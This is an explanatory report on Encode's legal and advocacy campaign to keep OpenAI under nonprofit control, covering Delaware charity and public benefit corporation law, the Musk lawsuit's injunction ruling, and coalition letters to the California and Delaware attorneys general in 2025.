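# Encode's campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control

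## OpenAI's structure, the plan to change it, and who Encode is

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 the charity controlled a for-profit subsidiary, which raised money from investors and built the products. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to put a for-profit company in charge of the business. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had already sued the company in federal court in California. Encode, a small youth-led group that works on AI policy, asked that court to block the change, though it was not a party to the case. The judge refused to block the change before trial. Encode then turned to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised version of the plan.

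Most of the argument has been about whose interests the people running OpenAI must put first, and who can sue them if they don't.

### The charity and its 2019 subsidiary

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit corporation without shareholders. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes its founding certificate of 8 December 2015. Under the certificate, the charity's purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public", and the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate irrevocably dedicates the charity's property to those purposes. If the charity closes, any remaining property must go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government.

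When it launched publicly a few days later, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk and Sam Altman, now the chief executive, were co-chairs. Backers committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later said it had received only about $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. In its application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it did not intend to help develop commercial products, as ABC News reported in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

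But OpenAI needed more and more computing power. According to its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, its 2020 language model, GPT-3, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By 2018 the board had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power it needed. OpenAI put the cost of building AGI (artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work") at about $10 billion.

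In 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and tried to write the contracts so that the investors would never be in charge. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company.

The charity wholly owned a manager entity, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run the subsidiary. Investors and employees had a claim on profits but did not run the business. The charity's board therefore governed the company directly, with a manager's authority, which is considerably greater than a shareholder's power to vote for directors.

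OpenAI also capped what investors could receive. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to the charity. The round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could together collect somewhat more than $10 billion before reaching the cap. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The surplus mattered because OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

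Under the operating agreement, the contract that governs the subsidiary, the company's duty to the mission and the principles of OpenAI's Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, former OpenAI staff and advocates that included Encode, quoted this sentence in a letter to the two attorneys general. Everyone who invested in the company or worked there signed papers accepting this priority. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

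The Charter is a one-page statement of principles from 2018, in which OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". (A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, or for a given purpose.) The Charter's most unusual promise, the stop-and-assist commitment, was that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project got close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to AGI in which nobody would have time to be careful. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

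That is a strange promise for a company to make, and a fairly weak one. The Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is to building AGI, so in practice OpenAI would decide. Still, the operating agreement ranked the Charter's principles above profit, and OpenAI treated the clause as part of its safety design. *Planning for AGI and beyond* grouped it with the profit cap, which was meant to keep OpenAI from being tempted to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous along the way.

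The charity's board used its power most visibly in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, after nearly all of the company's employees had backed him. The episode is awkward for both sides of the later dispute because the board clearly had the legal power to fire the head of the business but could not keep him out.

### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI published its proposal on 27 December 2024 as *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in this case OpenAI's mission. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own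 staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI wanted to change its structure mainly to raise money. It wrote that other companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to back OpenAI on that scale. Five months later, it told California's attorney general in a letter that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change the structure soon.

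This account is OpenAI's own, and the letter names no investors. OpenAI had also reached a valuation of $157 billion under the old structure. But if the investment behind that valuation was conditional on ending the structure, the figure is little evidence of whether OpenAI could have kept raising capital without the change. The competition was real. In the same letter, OpenAI cited Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google's plan to spend $75 billion.

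OpenAI's second reason was that the charity's shares would make it "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", whereas under the existing arrangement it could not easily do much beyond controlling the for-profit. Whether that is a gain depends on what one thinks the charity is for. A foundation that funds hospitals and schools does good, but it does not decide when a powerful AI system is safe to release.

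OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". In 2019 it had presented much the same restriction as a safeguard. Encode wanted to keep the restriction because it stopped the board from directly considering investors' interests.

### What each kind of board owes, and to whom

Delaware law governs both the charity and the proposed PBC, and it asks different things of their directors.

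The leading case on charities is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 dispute over a family foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The public cannot sue to enforce that duty, so the attorney general does so on its behalf. The court also said that judges will not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if they are valid on their face, so those in control must serve the charity's purpose but have fairly wide latitude in how they do it.

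Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and Fortune (2025) gave the online education platform Coursera as an example. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate. They owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help. Only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue over how the directors balance these interests. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

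Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready to launch. Its safety staff want three more months to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Waiting will cost $500 million in sales and let a competitor get to market first.

A charity's board has to consider which choice better serves the mission, and the $500 million matters only as a means to that end. The board could legitimately decide to launch because the money might pay for safety research, or because a less careful rival might gain ground during a delay. Protecting investors' returns is not a legitimate reason, and if the directors knowingly accepted a serious danger to the public for that purpose, the attorney general could take them to court.

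A PBC's directors must weigh the $500 million loss in its own right, because they have to consider the interests of the people who would bear it. They may still choose either the delay or the launch. The statute protects either decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, so directors who would lose money from the delay could vote on it. OpenAI's 2019 rules had barred directors with a stake from voting on conflicts of this kind.

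No court had ruled on these duties when OpenAI announced its plan. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first decision, which came in July 2026. Stockholders had sued a committee of directors over a financing that would give investors nearly 85% of a private PBC. The court dismissed the claims. It held that a PBC's directors must balance all three sets of interests even when they sell control of the company, rather than simply pursue the best value for stockholders as directors of an ordinary corporation must.

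A PBC board that chose the three-month delay would therefore probably face little legal risk from its investors. This weakens the cruder argument against PBCs, that the law forces them to chase profit. But the same protection covers a board that launches, so it would not compel a delay even when the danger is serious. Stockholders also have a simpler remedy than a lawsuit, because by default they elect the directors.

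### Encode and the lawsuit it joined from outside

Sneha Revanur launched Encode, first called Encode Justice, in July 2020, according to *Sneha Revanur*, her biography on the group's website. She was a high-school student in San Jose, California, and had just taken part in a successful campaign against a state plan to let an algorithm set bail terms, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* reported a year later. The group began with issues like that one, then took up deepfakes, children's safety online, autonomous weapons and, eventually, the risks of much more powerful AI.

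Encode's best-known work before the OpenAI dispute was on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to take extra precautions against catastrophic risks. Encode co-sponsored the bill, which in California means formally backing a legislator's bill as an outside group. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Encode described itself in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) as a network of over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, but Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, put its staff at three in October 2025. OpenAI later demanded to know who was paying for Encode's work.

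Musk, not Encode, started the court case. He had left the charity's board in February 2018 and later founded a competing AI company, xAI. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI, Microsoft and others in federal court in Oakland, arguing that they had turned a charity he helped fund into a vehicle for private profit. OpenAI has responded that Musk is a competitor who stands to gain if it falters. Both claims can be true, and Musk's mixed motives were a problem for anyone who agreed with him about OpenAI's structure but little else.

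An amicus brief lets someone who is not a party to a case submit a written argument, though the judge has wide discretion over whether to accept it. The filer cannot add claims to the suit or settle it. Encode used its brief to support only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring.

That request was for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an action until the case is decided. Judges grant these sparingly, because they restrain a defendant who has not yet lost. The US Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and the person asking has to show four things:

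- they will probably win the case in the end;
- without the order they will probably suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours them;
- the order would be in the public interest.

Encode wrote mainly about the public interest. It could help Musk much less on the first two points, which depended on his own claims against OpenAI and on harm to him.

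## The December 2024 brief and the court's ruling

Encode filed its brief on 27 December 2024, within a day of OpenAI publishing its plan. It supported only one of the four requests in Musk's motion, which was to halt OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit. In the other three, Musk asked the court to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from discouraging investors from backing rivals, to keep the two companies from sharing board members or sensitive information, and to stop the charity from doing business with companies in which the defendants had a stake. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers later quoted all four requests in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

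Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI, Microsoft, and two individual defendants with ties to Microsoft, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, did not. Microsoft also filed a written opposition to Encode, which Law360 lists among the case documents. Encode declared that no party's lawyers had written any part of the brief and that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for it.

### Safety as a public interest

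Encode began with the rule that federal judges in the western states must consider the public interest when an injunction would affect people beyond the parties. It argued that the safety of advanced AI was such an interest, and quoted a one-sentence statement, signed by Altman, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode added that the judge did not have to believe in that risk, because AI was already causing problems such as disinformation and lost jobs.

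It also cited opinion polls. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates for AI regulation, 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

Few people would dispute that the public has an interest in safe AI, and the polls are evidence that people worry about AI. They are not evidence that people think a charity's board would make it safer. The public interest could also favour OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) had written that it was critical for the US to keep its lead in AI, and that Musk wanted the court to stop OpenAI from pursuing its mission effectively. If OpenAI lost its funding because of an injunction and a less careful company took the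 lead, the public might end up worse off. So Encode also had to show that nonprofit control itself made AI safer.

### Replacing a duty with a balance

In its main legal argument, Encode contrasted the duties of a charity's directors with those of a PBC's directors. Encode relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* and on a later Delaware case, *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), in which the court read *Oberly* to mean that a charity's board owes fiduciary duties to the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI described its beneficiary as humanity. Encode wrote that the duty to humanity "would evaporate" once a PBC's directors were balancing interests instead.

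The contrast is real, but Encode overstated one side when it described the charity as "bound by law to ensure the safety of advanced AI". In the purpose clause of its certificate, OpenAI promises technology that will benefit the public but does not mention safety. Encode took the safety language from OpenAI's 2022 tax return and its 2017 registration with California. To find a duty to ensure safety in the certificate, a court would have to decide that unsafe AI does not benefit the public, which it might well do.

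Humanity cannot sue to enforce OpenAI's mission under either the 2019 structure or the December 2024 plan. But the plan would have paid OpenAI's charity in shares of the public benefit corporation (PBC), almost certainly enough to meet the 2% threshold for a lawsuit in section 367 of Delaware's corporate code. The charity could therefore still have defended the mission. To do so, it would have had to persuade a court that the PBC's directors had balanced competing interests unlawfully, whereas under the 2019 structure it could give the company an order.

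### Stopping for a rival and cancelling the equity

Encode named two particular protections that the restructuring would remove.

Encode first asked in the brief how a company that had to seek returns for investors could legally keep the stop-and-assist commitment. A PBC probably could, because its directors could decide that helping a safer rival served the company's stated mission, and they would probably be safe from a lawsuit. The greater obstacle would be the stockholders, who would be unlikely to re-elect a board that had stopped competing.

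It is also doubtful that anyone could have forced OpenAI to keep the promise under the old structure. The Charter is a public statement of principles, not a contract with a rival lab or the public. The operating agreement put those principles above profit, but the investors who signed it had little reason to complain if OpenAI failed to help a competitor. An attorney general might have argued that breaking the promise betrayed the charity's purpose, but OpenAI could have answered that no rival qualified.

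The charity's board could have stopped competing without weighing investors' losses for their own sake. The restructuring would mainly have taken away that freedom, because a PBC's board has to weigh them.

The other protection was more drastic. In an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI had just published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode said the charity's board obviously could not do this after the restructuring, and that is very likely right. A company might in principle write such a power into its shares, but OpenAI was restructuring to offer investors "conventional equity".

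Encode's evidence for this power was Altman's description of it, and the brief did not cite a contract term saying when or how the board could use it. Cancelling the equity would also have wiped out the stakes of OpenAI's employees, whose cooperation the board would have needed in an emergency.

### November 2023 as a test of nonprofit control

The board had learned how much it depended on those employees after it dismissed Altman in November 2023, an episode that Encode's brief did not mention. The directors said that he had not been consistently candid with them and explained little more. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, which made the employees' threat to leave credible. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

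Nonprofit control failed if it means that a board can overrule the people running the business and make the decision last. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had influence because it could offer the staff jobs. Many employees also had a financial stake in the company's success. A board that tried to cancel everyone's equity would presumably have met even stronger resistance.

The dismissal was an imperfect test of the board's power, however, because the directors did not point to a dangerous model or ask the staff to delay a launch. Employees who rebelled over an unexplained dismissal might have behaved differently if the board had shown them evidence of a serious danger. Even after failing once, the board's power may still influence people who want to avoid provoking its use again. The episode is good evidence that the safeguard Encode defended was weaker than its brief implied,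 but it gives little reason to remove that safeguard, because the December 2024 plan offered nothing stronger.

### Whether control has a price

Encode argued that control over the development of AGI is itself one of the charity's assets, and that the charity should not sell it to a for-profit company at any price. It cited OpenAI's warning to investors that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" and Altman's remark to a journalist that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both statements are true, Encode reasoned, control over such an event is "priceless", and no payment could make up for losing it.

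Encode cited no case or statute for this, and it would be an unusual rule. Charities often sell valuable assets, and their boards have to judge whether the price is fair. The argument also assumes that OpenAI will be the company that builds AGI and that the charity's control will then make a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has a one-in-four chance of getting there first, and that the board's control would change the outcome in one of every five such cases. Control would then matter in one case out of twenty. That might still be worth more than any buyer could offer, but the charity would not obviously be right to refuse every offer, particularly if the money could make AI safer in some of the other nineteen cases.

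OpenAI replied by pointing to the charity's new wealth, which could certainly do some kinds of good. But the certificate dedicates the charity's property to AI technology that benefits the public, so spending on health care or schools is not clearly a fair exchange for control of an AI company. The shares the charity receives as payment will also lose much of their value if AGI makes money matter much less, which is the future where control would have mattered most. If AGI does not arrive, OpenAI is an ordinary technology company, and the charity might do better with the shares than with control.

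The argument therefore works best against OpenAI, which had made the predictions that the argument depends on. Someone who doubts that AGI is near, or that OpenAI will build it first, has much less reason to accept the argument.

### What Hinton and Russell said

Two prominent AI scientists backed the filing in a press release that Encode (2024) issued on 29 December. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, said that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit. Letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient", he said, would send a very bad message to others in the field.

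Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the board was giving up the ability to stop OpenAI from "exposing humanity to existential risk", and with it the charity's reason to exist. He called it abhorrent that "only" investors' profit-and-loss calculations should decide whether humanity survives. The word "only" is an overstatement, since a PBC's directors must also consider the public benefit.

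Encode's lawyers signed the brief. Neither man wrote or signed it, and their statements appeared only in the press release. Their support brought Encode attention and credibility, but it was not expert evidence before the court.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft answered

OpenAI filed its opposition to the injunction on 13 December, two weeks before Encode's brief, so it was responding to Musk rather than Encode. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI calling the motion "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor". Much of the dispute was about competition law. OpenAI said Musk could not name one investor who had refused to fund xAI because of a boycott, and Microsoft argued that it was an investor in OpenAI rather than a direct competitor.

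On the conversion, OpenAI argued there was no evidence that it had solicited Musk's donations on the condition that it stay a nonprofit. It also disputed his right to sue and pointed to signs that he had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

The emails in OpenAI's post of 13 December were embarrassing for Musk. In November 2015 he had written that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", which is similar to what OpenAI proposed nine years later. In September 2017 he had registered a public benefit corporation as a possible new home for the work. These facts did not undermine Encode's argument, because Encode had made no deal with Musk and was not relying on his consistency. The post also contains an email that rather helps Encode, in which Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology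 that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

OpenAI also objected to the word "conversion". In its April 2025 court filing, it said the nonprofit would continue to exist (OpenAI, 2025). This is accurate, but Encode's complaint was that the charity would lose control of the business, which could happen even if the charity continued to exist.

### The order of 4 March 2025

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four of Musk's requests. Three failed because the plaintiffs lacked evidence or had no right to bring the claim. The request about the conversion came closer to being granted.

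Musk had given OpenAI more than $44 million, and the legal question was whether those gifts had created a contract or a charitable trust, which is an obligation to use donated assets only for the donor's intended purpose. There was no signed agreement, and Musk relied mainly on emails. In one from September 2017, he told the other founders either to leave and do something on their own or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

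Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of a commitment. But she noted evidence that Musk himself had considered a for-profit. She concluded that his chance of winning was "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

Encode had concentrated on the public interest. Federal courts in California can let a strong showing on one part of the test make up for a weaker showing on another, so a strong public-interest argument might in theory have been enough even if Musk's claim was a toss-up. Gonzalez Rogers described that approach, but she treated the other parts of the test as "derivative of, and dependent on, the first", which concerned the strength of Musk's claim. If OpenAI had never made Musk a binding promise, there was no breach to prevent, and so no public interest in preventing one.

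Encode's argument was based on the charity's duties under its certificate of incorporation and Delaware law, so it did not depend on any promise to Musk or on what Altman wrote in an email. But Musk's claim was about his own donations, and Encode could not add its own claim to his lawsuit.

The judge did agree that the public would benefit from an injunction if a trust existed and the restructuring put its purposes at risk. She quoted the certificate's promise that the technology would benefit the public. She also found that using the public's money, meaning the tax deductions donors receive, to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". She did not discuss AI risk or the Charter in this part of the order, or mention Encode's brief anywhere in it. Her reasoning overlaps with part of Encode's conclusion, but it is not evidence that the brief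 persuaded her.

Gonzalez Rogers cited "the public interest at stake" and offered a trial in autumn 2025 on the trust claim and perhaps the related contract claims. The full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028. Musk's lawyer said they intended to accept the offer, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The trial came after autumn 2025, and in May 2026 the judge dismissed the claims because Musk had sued too late, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

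People who wanted to stop the restructuring found the order encouraging. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the judge had signalled that the core claim could have merit, and that the main obstacle was standing, meaning Musk's legal right to bring it. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous forum post by a non-lawyer, disputes this, citing a footnote in which Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's standing sufficient for the purposes of the motion. The footnote is clear, and the post is right that the unresolved question was whether a trust existed. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, read the order similarly. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), he said that there "might well be a charitable trust", but that the court needed more evidence.

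### Which outside briefs the court accepted

The court accepted Encode's brief but refused one from twelve former OpenAI employees. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked permission to file their brief on 11 April 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. The former employees argued that removing the nonprofit's controlling role would betray staff and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

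On 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) turned them down in a footnote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that their brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. This explanation is a little odd, since Encode's brief had also offered facts, including poll results and Altman's text message.

Timing probably explains more of the difference, as the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* suggests. Encode submitted its brief when the judge had to consider the public interest. By April she was deciding whether Musk's complaint stated valid legal claims, and the former employees' experience of OpenAI had little bearing on that.

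The court had also accepted a brief on the injunction from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who, unlike Encode, could bring her own case.

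## Letters to the attorneys general and OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025

After the March ruling, opponents of the restructuring needed someone with a clear right to bring the case. Musk had to prove that his donations had created a trust, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its charitable assets in California, and in both states the attorney general is responsible for making sure that charities serve their purposes.

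The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Musk had named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI because Bonta had not responded to attempts to add him as a plaintiff. Musk also asked to sue in California's name. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, pointing out that Musk appeared to have a financial interest in OpenAI's assets through xAI, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete.

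The attorneys general also had leverage without going to court. OpenAI had raised more than $46 billion since October, and investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if the company missed its restructuring deadlines, the first of which was at the end of 2025. A long investigation might therefore have been nearly as damaging as a lawsuit. Encode, however, could only try to persuade the two officials to act.

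### The letter of 17 April

The coalition Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April and published the letter six days later. Its main authors were Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi of Encode; and Tyler Whitmer, who ran Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and had signed Encode's December brief as its lawyer. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, also signed, and Encode later called him a lead author. The other signatories included Hinton, Russell, nine former OpenAI employees besides Hedley, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Hinton said he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk".

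The coalition listed six safeguards and judged what would happen to each. The last column of the table comes from the coalition's second letter, from May, after OpenAI had revised the plan.

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
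| Investors' profits are capped and the charity gets the rest | Yes | Rumoured no | No |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the charity | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Altman himself had named the first five when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, where he said OpenAI's structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission. The coalition asked what had changed. It also found a 2019 comment in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had not become a PBC because it needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter and full control by the nonprofit.

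The fifth safeguard had barely featured in the argument until then. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's existing technology but not to AGI. If OpenAI built AGI, the charity could offer cheap access to it, or even hand it to a government. Under the December 2024 plan, AGI would presumably belong to the PBC. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing whether to drop the AGI exclusion from their contract.

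### What the letter added to the brief

Encode had argued in December that no price could compensate the charity for losing control, but had cited no legal authority. The coalition now cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case in which a California appeal court held that a new use of charitable assets must fit the charity's purpose, however desirable the use may be. That ruling is a good answer to OpenAI's promise of work in health care and education.

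The coalition's other main example was the Milton Hershey School Trust, a Pennsylvania charity that tried to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company in 2002. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. This case is closer to OpenAI's situation, though a Pennsylvania decision is not binding in Delaware or California.

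The coalition also asked what OpenAI was paying for control. Under the December plan, the charity would swap its economic interest for shares of fair value. It already owned that interest, so most of the promised wealth was its own property converted into shares. OpenAI had not put a value on the control the charity would also give up.

The coalition used an analogy to explain why money was the wrong measure. It described a nonprofit, set up to make nuclear technology safe, that controls the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sells that control to a company so that it can do other charitable work. Most people would think the nonprofit had abandoned its job. Altman himself had made a similar comparison in 2015, when he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk.

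The Manhattan Project analogy illustrates the mismatch between the charity's purpose and its proposed spending well, but it is a worse guide to the value of control. OpenAI had several close rivals, while the Manhattan Project had none, although its scientists did not know that. Lovely, who was broadly sympathetic to the letter, suggested that a truly independent charity with $150 billion might serve the mission better than control would, if its task were to lobby for binding safeguards on every AI company. OpenAI had not proposed anything like that, but the suggestion does show that "no price" is too strong.

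OpenAI defended itself mainly by citing competition. In a court filing of 9 April, it said every significant rival could offer conventional equity to investors and employees. The coalition replied that being more competitive helps OpenAI's mission only if the world is better off with OpenAI ahead of its rivals. It listed reasons to doubt this, including reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team.

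Those reports are awkward for the coalition too, because what they describe happened under nonprofit control. The coalition acknowledged the problem in a footnote and said that broken commitments should be enforced. How convincing that is depends on whether one expects the attorneys general to enforce them, since the charity's board apparently had not.

Besides asking the attorneys general to halt the restructuring, the coalition posed 13 questions for them to investigate, including whether directors would personally receive shares and who would have recourse if the public benefit corporation did something clearly harmful to humanity. It wanted all six safeguards kept and a stronger board, with its own staff and budget and a majority of members who had no financial interest in the company. It also asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's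 decision.

OpenAI did not reply when Obsolete asked for comment on the letter.

### OpenAI changes the plan

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The business would still become a PBC, but the charity would control it and be a large shareholder. OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general.

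That explanation is plausible, because the two offices were the only critics that clearly could sue OpenAI over its charitable purpose. Encode's share of the credit is much harder to judge, because OpenAI did not name the "civic leaders." They might include the coalition, a separate group of more than 50 California nonprofit leaders who had petitioned Bonta in early April, or people OpenAI had chosen to advise it.

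The company also confirmed that it would abolish the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This reason is odd because the cap on the earliest investors, 100 times their money, was designed for the case where OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. If competition keeps profits ordinary, those investors will never reach the cap, and abolishing it costs the charity nothing. Later investors had lower caps that might have had an effect sooner, so the change was presumably worth more to them.

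### Electing directors and running a company

The coalition's second letter, also in May, was shorter and more technical. Its signatories were Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin, Whitmer's colleague Vivian Dong, and Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book about PBCs. Not For Private Gain called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction", but argued that what OpenAI called "control" was much weaker than the control the charity already had.

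In the earlier example, safety staff want to delay a launch by three months. Under the 2019 structure, the charity manages the company and can order the delay, which a shareholder cannot do even with a majority of the votes. In *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court said that shareholders can ordinarily elect directors, remove them in some circumstances, and accept or reject fundamental transactions that the directors propose. As a shareholder of the PBC, the charity would therefore have to wait for the board to decide, learn of the decision, and replace the directors, by which time the model might be on sale.

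The replacements might also make the same decision, because the balancing duty applies to every PBC director, no matter who appointed them. The coalition pointed out that new directors facing the same facts might feel obliged to launch even if they expected the charity to fire them for it.

This argument is right about the duty but probably overstates how much the duty constrains anyone. The law would protect either choice, so directors who wanted the delay could almost always choose it, and a determined charity could keep looking until it found such directors. The more serious difficulty is that the charity would need to know about the danger early enough and be willing to dismiss a board in the middle of a dispute, and November 2023 was not an encouraging precedent for that.

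The coalition's third point was that the attorneys general would have less power over the company if the charity's board stopped running it. They supervise that board, so they can indirectly supervise the company while the board runs it. If the charity can only vote for directors, the attorneys general can ask whether it voted responsibly, but they have no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit first. Only the PBC's larger shareholders could sue over that, and a speaker on a Lawfare podcast doubted that shareholders would often sue a company for favouring them too much.

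The coalition proposed to fix this in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware lets a company adapt quite freely. The certificate should state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that all other interests come second. OpenAI should then do one of two things:

- give the charity by contract at least the powers it had under the 2019 operating agreement, above all the power to fire the PBC's executives and directors, and protect those powers from later amendment or dilution;
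- write some other means of enforcement into the certificate, at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general's existing oversight.

This was a considerable retreat from April. The coalition no longer asked the attorneys general to stop OpenAI from becoming a PBC. It set aside the profit caps and the ownership of AGI to concentrate on the legal duty, though it insisted that both issues still mattered. The retreat made sense because OpenAI said it needed ordinary shares to raise money, and the coalition had found a way for it to issue them without putting investors' interests on the same level as the mission.

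### OpenAI's defence of the May plan

OpenAI explained its plan more fully in a letter to Bonta on 15 May. OpenAI was responding to the California nonprofits' petition of 9 April, not to Encode's coalition, but the letter addressed many of the same issues.

OpenAI told Bonta that the charity would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the charity's consent to change its mission or sell the company. These powers are stronger than an ordinary shareholder's. The coalition had raised the question of whether the charity could fire directors because press reports suggested that OpenAI had not yet decided, and OpenAI's statement settled it.

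OpenAI conceded the coalition's point about the duty of the PBC's directors, writing that they "must balance three interests". It presented this as an advantage because the company would be accountable to investors while the charity kept it faithful to the mission. OpenAI did not offer to put the mission first in the certificate, or to let the charity manage the company or dismiss its executives directly.

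OpenAI also argued that it was not unusual for a charity to control a business, citing Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. But unlike OpenAI, whose investors were the reason for the dispute, that company has no outside shareholders whose interests could conflict with the foundation's, because the foundation owns it outright.

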